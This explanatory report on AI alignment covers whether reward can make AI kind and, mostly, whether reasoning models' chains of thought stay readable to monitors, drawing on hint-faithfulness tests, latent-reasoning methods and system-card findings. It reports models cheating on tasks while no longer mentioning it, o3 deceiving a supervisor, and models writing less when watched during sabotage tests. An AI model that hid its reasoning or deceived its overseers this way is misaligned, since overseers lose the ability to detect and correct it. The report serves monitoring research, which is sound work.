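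One reader hoped that developers could control the drift by repeatedly retraining the model's character between rounds of learning, and thought it more likely than not that the result would be "nice AIs". Byrnes replied that character training works because of patterns in human writing. If everyone who ever wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would teach it to lie. As a model moves further from what it learned in pretraining, such self-descriptions become a less reliable way to produce the conduct they describe. A separate, fixed judge would avoid this problem, but Byrnes expects a strong learner to find ways to fool it, while a weak correction would eventually fail to pull the model back.

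This worry is plausible for learning that goes on for centuries. It applies less to a system that only needs to do the cognitive work people do now, because human writing describes most of that work at length.

### Could a reward function make a system kind?

The obvious objection to Byrnes's argument is that people, on his own account, learn by reward and plan by consequences, yet most of them are not ruthless. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that evolution gave the brain, which makes people enjoy the company of friends and want the approval of those they admire. He has spent years trying to work out how this reward function works, in the hope that programmers could build something similar.

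He thinks a solution probably exists but is less sure that anyone could use it, since for all he knows, kindness might depend on growing up with a human body, among other people and at human speed. He also points out that some sociopaths are intelligent and successful, which suggests that a system could be highly capable without any social instincts. Developers who tested only for capability might never notice that those instincts were missing.

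A critic in the discussion of his argument doubted that the details of the brain mattered, and argued that selection for seeming like a good ally had been enough to make people kind. The critic thought developers could apply the same pressure to AI more effectively, because they can watch everything a system does, look inside it and test it in invented situations. The critic added that pretending to be a friend takes constant effort and usually fails.

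Byrnes answers that people easily keep two stories in mind when they discuss both a television drama and its actors. He thinks lying to friends is exhausting because of how it feels, so a system without those feelings would not find it exhausting. He adds that if developers use what they see inside a system to train it, they may teach it to hide its thoughts. Evolution also selected people's reward function itself, whereas developers usually write an AI's reward function and leave it fixed, so pressure on the AI's behaviour would not automatically give it the rewards that make people kind.

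Some evidence suggests that rewarding good conduct has broad effects. OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios, in fields such as health and education, to encourage traits like truthfulness and awareness of risk. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computing power, the resulting model did better on more than 80% of over 50 separate tests of good behaviour. The improvement extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted when testers tried to undermine it. So reward can spread good habits as well as bad ones, at least in a model that already has a concept of truthfulness.

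But we would expect high scores on such tests both from an honest model and from one that had learned what graders like. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded. Giving OpenAI's more truthful model conflicting beliefs about its grader and its developers would better test whether the training had changed its aims.

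## Whether machine reasoning stays in readable language

When a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise to a supervisor, researchers could tell that it had recognised the deception because it had said so in English before acting. A system like AlphaZero, which never learned a language, leaves no such record. Developers can make a language model's record harder to read, teach the model to leave things out of it, or let the model reason without words.

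### Why models reason in words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, describes readable reasoning as an opportunity that developers could easily lose. There are two reasons to expect readable reasoning in today's models. The first is that models learn to reason from human writing, and reinforcement learning starts from what they have learned. The second is that the transformer's architecture can make it necessary for a model to write out its reasoning.

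A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. Attention lets a layer use information from earlier tokens, but only what lower layers computed for them. The top layer's result can get back to the bottom only if the model turns it into a token and reads that token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each step of an argument takes two of them. The model can take at most 50 steps in a row before it has to write a token. An argument of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, needs at least 20 passes through the stack, with 19 written tokens in between.

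The minimum of nineteen tokens gives a reader little to examine. Models usually write far more, but mostly because they write in full sentences, and that habit could change. They also don't need to write down anything they can work out within one pass. Even a token that carries an intermediate result may not mean what it appears to mean. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2023 that language models can learn to encode information in ordinary-looking reasoning.

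A chain of thought is *faithful* if it gives the considerations that led to the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a looser standard, *monitorability*, which it defines as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". Unfaithful reasoning can still be well worth reading, just as a burglar's shopping list could reveal the plan without mentioning burglary if it included a crowbar and the dates of a neighbour's holiday.

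### How often the text mentions what drove the answer

Researchers can test faithfulness by introducing something likely to influence a model's answer and checking whether its chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

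Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Some hints gave somebody's opinion, and others put the answer in the question's metadata or in information the model should not have had. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted attempts, or about 29%.

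Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the wish to agree with someone (53.9%), influences that people also often fail to notice in themselves.

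These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so it would be unwise to compare DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9% directly with the 39% that Anthropic measured for an older DeepSeek model. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer learns much less. Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the working.

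Hint tests are also close to a worst case for readable reasoning, because a hint contains the answer and the model can use it without writing out any reasoning. A model planning a long fraud has more to work out and would have to write more of it down. A model that scores low on hint tests could therefore still expose a fraud in its chain of thought.

Another of Anthropic's experiments is more worrying because it involved training. Reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Nothing in the training had encouraged them to write about it.

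### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without first giving it examples of well-written reasoning. The training rewarded correct answers regardless of how readable the reasoning was. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its chains of thought grew longer and more effective, but they were often hard to read and switched between languages.

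DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, the version it released for general use, on a few thousand readable examples. It also added a small reward based on the proportion of words in the user's language. This made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced the model's performance. DeepSeek accepted that loss, though a company in closer competition might not.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published stranger transcripts from OpenAI reasoning models. In one that Joe Carlsmith later showed in his talk, the reasoning is about whether to cheat on a task. Some of it is clear, such as "they cannot see internal reasoning; but they can still run analysis", but most of the rest repeats phrases like "they parted illusions" and "they parted disclaimed marinade". A reader can tell that the reasoning concerns being caught, but not what the repeated phrases mean.

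The odd phrases could be a private vocabulary that helps the model reason, or they could be useless, since RLVR can make a phrase more common just because it happens to occur in successful attempts.

Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found some evidence for each explanation. Most of the models, though not Anthropic's Claude, produced some illegible reasoning and then returned to clear prose for the answer. When Jose made models answer from only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have contributed something. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more successful than the others. Legibility was also worse on harder questions, where people most need to follow the reasoning.

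Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it. In March 2026, OpenAI studied whether models could change their chains of thought on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. It found that they mostly struggled to, and that more reinforcement learning made them worse at it. This was reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it, but the finding did not hold for long.

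### Penalising what the model writes

In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to stop models from cheating by penalising them whenever they wrote about cheating in their reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the models kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

In October 2026 Google described a case where it had happened by accident. A penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the key passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

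- words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent
- the share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Suppose the run started with 100 cheats per 1,000 attempts, and cheating rose by the same 26% as its telltale features. About 11 of the 100 cheats would have been silent at the start. By the end, 46 of 126 cheats would have been silent, about four times as many. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

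Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from a single small run.

Not every reward for the text does this kind of damage. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that the danger comes from conflict between what the text must look like and what the model must work out to succeed. A reward for reasoning in French creates no conflict, because a model can describe a plan to cheat in French. A penalty for mentioning cheating does create one if cheating still earns a reward, and a penalty for length can too. In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips, and a length penalty led it to use abbreviations that no longer made clear what it was tracking. The researchers also found that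 conflicting rewards were harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce hidden reasoning failed.

Accidents like Google's seem easy to cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they trained on chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the investigation fairly convincing, and its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

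### Replacing words with vectors

A network that reasons in writing passes little information from the end of one pass to the start of the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. If the layer that produced it works with 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, its output could hold up to 160,000 bits, but the bottom layer can't access nearly all of this on the next pass. Latent reasoning removes the restriction by passing the numbers on directly.

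Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, does this as follows:

1. The model reads the question as usual, and the top layer produces a vector, meaning a list of numbers.
2. An ordinary model would convert this vector into probabilities for the next token and choose one. Coconut skips the conversion and feeds the vector back in at the bottom, where the next token would normally go.
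3. The model repeats this a set number of times.
4. It then switches back to words and writes its answer.

A model has to be trained to use its own vectors this way, so Hao and colleagues did it in stages. They first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on, while still training it to predict the remaining text.

They tested the method on GPT-2. The table compares it with a version that answered immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning. The figures in brackets are the average number of tokens or vectors generated.

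| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) |
| Logic puzzles that need planning (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) |

Coconut used less computation than written reasoning on both tasks but was more accurate only on the puzzles. Each puzzle asks the model to find a route through a network of facts, such as "every wug is a dax". Writing down a step commits the model to one route, while a vector can keep several possibilities open at once. The researchers found signs that the model did this and ruled out dead ends as it went.

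A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, keeps the words but does more work before each one. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. It has only eight layers. The first two turn the text into a vector e, the middle four form a block R that the model can repeat, and the last two produce the probabilities for the next token. The repeated part starts from a random vector s₀ and computes

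s₁ = R(e, s₀), s₂ = R(e, s₁), …

for as many rounds as the user chooses. With 32 rounds, the calculation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model has to store only eight. More rounds improved its answers on harder tasks, up to an amount of computation that would normally go with a model of about 50 billion parameters.

A recurrent-depth model still has to write a token after each set of rounds, so its long calculations still pass through text, but it can do more computation between tokens. With 132 layers, it has no more room for silent reasoning than an ordinary transformer of the same depth. Coconut, by contrast, can in principle go on for thousands of steps without writing anything.

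### Did a leading model reason this way?

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. The news alarmed many safety researchers, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* They feared that OpenAI would increase the number of rounds in later models and that its competitors would follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's calculation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra's calculation would pass through at most 200 before producing each token.

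That is a modest increase. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping is related to hiding a chain of thought at all. So one leading system apparently used a limited form of latent reasoning by late 2026, but no leading developer is known to have replaced written reasoning with vectors the way Coconut does.

Astra's reasoning nevertheless became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about their form 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In tests where it was supposed to carry out sabotage, Astra also wrote disproportionately less when it knew its reasoning was being read. But when OpenAI gave it a secret mathematics problem to solve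 alongside its main task, a monitor that saw everything the model wrote and did, and was looking for irrelevant mathematics, always detected it.

This control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI says it did not train on the reasoning directly and does not think the architecture explains the change. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He gives several reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise; they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning; and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

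The last of these has the best support. In November OpenAI reported that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, are more capable without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control over the reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that lower perplexity goes with greater ability without a chain of thought. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), based on the UK institute's pre-release tests of models, also finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

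If this is right, avoiding bad choices doesn't guarantee legible reasoning. A developer could leave the reasoning alone, keep an ordinary transformer and still find that each generation wrote down less of its thinking because it was better at predicting text. But the ability to solve problems without writing and control over written reasoning are only proxies for how much a model leaves out. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still write out its working, and most of the published evidence shows what models can leave out rather than what they usually leave out.

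Some critics also doubt that greater ability fully explains the decline in Astra, because it was larger than earlier trends suggested. Outsiders can't settle the question without training details that OpenAI has not published. Such changes can also go unnoticed for a while. Cheng points out that when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it had very strong control over its reasoning, because the test for this did not exist yet.

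### Can anyone read the vectors?

Latent reasoning would matter less if people could translate it into words. Hao and colleagues tried this on a problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. They ran Coconut's first vector through the model's final step, which normally picks a token, to see which words it was closest to. The top candidates included "180" and "9", the results of the two natural first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. In this case the vector was more informative than a written step, which would have shown only one of them.

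Barez and colleagues survey a family of more powerful methods for putting vectors into words. Some have a language model answer questions about a vector, much as natural language autoencoders describe one in sentences. But Coconut was an easy case, because it had learned its vectors as substitutes for written steps and the researchers already knew what a sensible first step would be. Training a system through reward alone would put less pressure on its vectors to stay close to words.

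In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked inside Geiping's recurrent-depth model and found little evidence that it worked through arithmetic problems step by step as it looped. How readable a vector was depended heavily on which layer of the repeated block it came from. They also found that extra rounds improved the model's arithmetic only slightly, leaving it far behind models that wrote out their steps. At least at that size, looping was a poor substitute for a written chain of thought, so developers had little reason to give it up.

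### Keeping the reasoning in the text

There is also reason to expect written reasoning to remain useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore have a smaller model reason for longer to match a larger model's results while putting more of its work into words. This takes extra computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Companies would have to be willing to accept that, and the approach would not help with tasks that a smaller model couldn't do however long it reasoned.

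Training might restore some of the legibility that other training removes. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a final stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure informativeness by mutual information, the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model says yes to half of a set of requests. Before reading the reasoning, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer. If the reasoning lets the observer predict the answer 97% of the time, about 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.8 bits of information.

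Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models: one that had learned to compress its chain of thought, one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and one that had become less open after training on invented documents. All three became easier to monitor. The method rewards the text but doesn't penalise the model for admitting anything, so it avoids the conflict in Google's run. Its weakness is that reasoning can predict an answer very well without giving the real motive for it. For example, a model that wrote "I will approve this request" without saying why would score highly.
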